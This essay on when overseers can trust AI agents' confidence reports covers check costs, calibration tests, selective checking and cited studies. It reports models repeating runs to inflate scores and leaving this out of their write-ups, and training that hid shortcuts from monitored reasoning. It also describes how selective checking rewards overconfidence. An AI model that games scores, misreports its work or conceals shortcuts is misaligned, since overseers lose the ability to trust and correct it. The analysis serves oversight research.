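### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an overseer loses 10 points for accepting failed work and 3 points for each check, and a check catches every failure. If the work has probability p of being right, accepting it unchecked loses 10(1 − p) points on average. This is more than 3 when p is below 0.7, so the overseer should check the work in that case.

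In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviews of Gemini 3 Pro's work estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, but only 22% of it succeeded. An overseer who believed the 77% would skip the check, expecting to lose 2.3 by accepting the work, when the actual expected loss is 7.8.

The overseer applies the threshold to each estimate separately, so the average is only a rough guide. Kaddour and colleagues also found that 72% of failed tasks received an estimate of at least 70% with ordinary reviews, compared with 45% with reviews that looked for bugs. The three models failed 72% of their tasks on average, so accepted failures would cost this overseer about 5.2 per task with ordinary reviews and 3.2 with bug-finding ones. Checking everything would cost 3 per task and require no forecasts.

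Real checks miss some failures. If a check catches 70% of them, the expected cost of checking rises to 3 + 3(1 − p). If escalation costs 5 and prevents all losses, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to accept work when confidence is above 57%, check it between 33% and 57%, and escalate it below 33%.

Whether to stop a run depends on the work still to do. If success is worth 8 units and finishing the run would use 2, continuing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 25%. Three quarters of the way through Claude Opus 4.5's runs, its average estimate of that chance was 17%, while the true success rate was 27%. An overseer who trusted that average would abandon runs that were, on average, just worth finishing.

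### What rescaling can repair

Platt scaling, which uses a record of past outcomes to correct stated probabilities, made GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews almost perfectly calibrated. An overseer who accepted all of the model's work because its average estimate was 73% would lose 6.5 per task. After rescaling, most estimates are close to the true success rate of 35%, so the overseer checks the work and loses only 3 per task.

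But checking everything costs 3 anyway. To bring the cost below 3, the overseer has to use the reports to find a group of tasks with a success rate above 70%. Rescaling the reports cannot produce such a group when the original reports barely separate successes from failures, as GPT's did.

Good discrimination saves money, though perhaps less than one would expect. Forecasters A and B predicted whether the model would solve each of 100 problems, and it solved 40. A said 40% every time, so an overseer using A's forecasts would check every answer, at a cost of 300. With B's forecasts, the overseer would accept 50 answers, 12 of them wrong, and check the other 50, for a total of 120 + 150 = 270. At these prices, B's forecasts save only a tenth of the cost of using A's, even though B's AUROC is 0.875. A perfect forecaster would bring the cost down to 180.

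Rescaling also assumes that new tasks resemble old ones. Suppose reports of 90% confidence came true 80% of the time on routine bugs but come true only half the time on an unfamiliar codebase. The old correction still gives 80%, so the overseer accepts work with an expected loss of 5.

### A test that needs no answers

Outcomes can take months to arrive, and sometimes nobody ever learns them. An overseer can still detect some miscalibration by comparing estimates from two stages of the same runs. Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let q₁ and q₂ be the earlier and later estimates. If q₁ is calibrated, the runs that received any given estimate succeed at exactly that rate. Averaging over all the runs gives E[q₁] = E[Y]. The same argument gives E[q₂] = E[Y], and therefore

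E[q₁] = E[q₂].

The success rate no longer appears, so the overseer doesn't need to know it. The result resembles the theorem of no expected net update. That theorem concerns one reasoner's successive beliefs, but the two estimates here can come from different agents.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimates during the run were 0.58, 0.37 and 0.17. The first and last differ by 0.41, so at least one of them must differ from the success rate by 0.205 or more, whatever that rate is. The first turned out to be 0.31 too high and the last 0.10 too low.

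The test depends on the average change, not on how many estimates fall. A calibrated forecaster's estimates could fall by one point in 97 runs out of 100, as long as they rose by about 32 points in the other three. The averages of the first and second estimates must also cover the same runs. If easy runs finish before the second estimate, the average can fall even when every estimate is calibrated.

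Passing the test is only weak evidence that a model's estimates are accurate. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 67% a quarter of the way through its runs and 63% halfway, which is nearly consistent, but both figures are about 30 points too high. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a different experiment in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, and its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. They suggest that seeing its own earlier answers may have stabilized the model, so an overseer who repeats a question until the estimate stops changing may only be measuring that effect.

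Equal averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the estimates rise from 70% to 90% and the other half fall from 30% to 10%. The average is 50% both times, but anyone who sees the first estimate can predict which way it will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this by fitting the line

Δb = β₁b + β₀,

where b is the initial belief and Δb is the change in it. The slope β₁ should be zero for a reasoner whose later beliefs take full account of its earlier information. In the example it is 1.

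He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, debates about opinions and decisions about which research papers to accept. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions the average slope was only 0.037 per reasoning step, but the effect can add up over a long chain. Steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores. A separate model inferred the beliefs from the text, so some of the pattern may reflect how that model interprets increasingly emphatic writing.

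A forecaster can be calibrated and still fail the slope test. If the later forecaster always states the overall success rate, it is calibrated, but it ignores the information the earlier forecaster had, so the slope is −1.

### When only doubtful work gets checked

An overseer can use confidence reports to send doubtful work to human reviewers and accept the rest automatically. Kaddour and colleagues warn that this is dangerous if the estimates are poorly calibrated. This practice also makes poor calibration hard to discover.

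Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40, and gets half of each group right. The overseer checks the 40 doubtful tasks, finds 20 successes, and concludes that the reports are accurate. The 60 unchecked tasks include 30 failures, which cost 300, while checking all 60 would have cost 180. Checking more doubtful tasks would not reveal the problem, because the overseer would still see only results from below the confidence threshold. Some of the accepted failures will be discovered when they cause damage, but that may be much later.

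The overseer can avoid this by also checking a random sample of the confident work. A 10% sample adds six checks per 100 tasks. If the 90% reports are accurate, each extra check costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of 1, so the sample costs a net 12 per 100 tasks. After 1,000 tasks the overseer has 60 results. About six of them would be failures if the reports were accurate, compared with about 30 for this system.

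Selective checking can also distort training. If a developer rewards a system whenever the overseer does not reject its work, a confident report earns the reward even when the work is wrong, because the overseer does not check it. The system then earns the most reward by always reporting more than 70% confidence, whatever its real chance of success.

### Three ways a report can fail

A system's reported confidence can be wrong because the system has no calibrated belief, because it has one but does not state it, or because training rewards have shaped what it states. It helps to know which, because the remedies differ. More information or computation may give the system a better belief, and a different prompt may bring out an unstated one. If rewards have shaped the statement, the developer has to change the training or find evidence that doesn't depend on the system's report.

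*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives a likely example of a missing belief. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. One recurring problem was that the agents judged poorly what makes research good enough to publish. An agent that misjudges this standard cannot reliably estimate its chance of meeting it, however well it understands its own code.

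### Doubt that does not reach the answer

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found signs of unstated beliefs in models that take video as well as text. They made 1,404 matched pairs of questions about simulated physical events. In each pair, one question had a clear answer and the other did not, for example because a wall hid the outcome or the video stopped too early.

GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, declined to answer only 10% of the unanswerable questions. When told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it declined 57%, and its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. The researchers also trained probes on the hidden states of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 on types of question they had not seen in training. They did about as well on cases where the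 model had confidently answered an unanswerable question.

Pramono and colleagues found that in 17–24% of the reasoning traces they examined, models expressed doubt that was missing from their answers. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline to answer more often. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, which expressed doubt most often, declined only 29% of unanswerable questions, compared with 38% for the version without reasoning. The researchers suggest that training may reward committed answers, but they did not test this. The models also lacked evidence that more reasoning could not supply, such as what is behind a wall, so the results may not carry over to unfinished computations.

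The evidence is mixed on whether an overseer who can read a model's reasoning should treat any expression of doubt as a warning. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses from 15 small open models. Responses that expressed uncertainty were right less often, by 14 percentage points for language models and 16 for models that also take images. But when the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B attempted the same question eight times, its attempts with and without expressed doubt were almost equally accurate. Its doubt therefore seems to track how hard the question is rather than whether a particular attempt is right, much like the early probes.

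Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning seemed a far better sign of a correct answer. Accuracy was 72 to 80 points higher in responses that showed it. However, GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled each response, and may have labelled the confidence appropriate because the answer was right. The difference would probably be smaller for an overseer who doesn't have the answer.

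A model's written reasoning may be even less informative. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models documents that contradicted known facts. When different instructions led a model to opposite answers to the same question, its written reasoning was 96% as similar as when its answers agreed. Self-rated confidence was slightly informative. On obscure facts, it correlated at 0.134 with whether the model had known the answer beforehand, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

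### Overstated results and hidden shortcuts

Research write-ups can leave out what the agent knew about its own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training method. Fable's method brought no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by chance. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points.

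The transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because the models had the relevant information.

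There is more direct evidence that training can change what a model discloses. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs that the model was taking shortcuts to a high score rose by 26% during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

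An overseer who counted mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. The run was small, did not contribute to any released model, and concerned shortcuts rather than confidence. But a penalty for expressing doubt could similarly remove stated doubt without improving the answers. Calibration rewards avoid this incentive by rewarding accurate probabilities, though they require known outcomes.

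### How much weight to give a report

Confidence reports may be worth relying on in some settings. They are easy to collect, and the system may have information about its work that nobody else has, as the research agents did. Training has also produced well-calibrated reports on familiar questions with checkable answers. If random checks keep confirming the reports on one kind of task, and training has not rewarded overconfidence, an overseer can sensibly use them to decide what to check.

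Few agents doing long tasks meet those conditions today, so it is safer to combine their reports with other evidence. Suppose an agent succeeds at 35% of its tasks and reports at least 70% confidence on 60% of its successes and 50% of its failures. By Bayes' rule, such a report multiplies the odds of success by 60/50 = 1.2, which raises the probability from 35% to 39%, so the overseer should still check the work. Now suppose automatic tests pass 95% of successes and 20% of failures. Passing these tests multiplies the odds by 4.75 and raises the probability from 35% to 72%, enough to accept the work without a further check. Adding a confident report would raise it to 75%.

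Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the agent's confidence is unrelated to the test results, both among successes and among failures. If the agent is confident because it has already seen the tests pass, the calculation counts the same evidence twice. The overseer can reduce this problem by using tests the agent has not seen.
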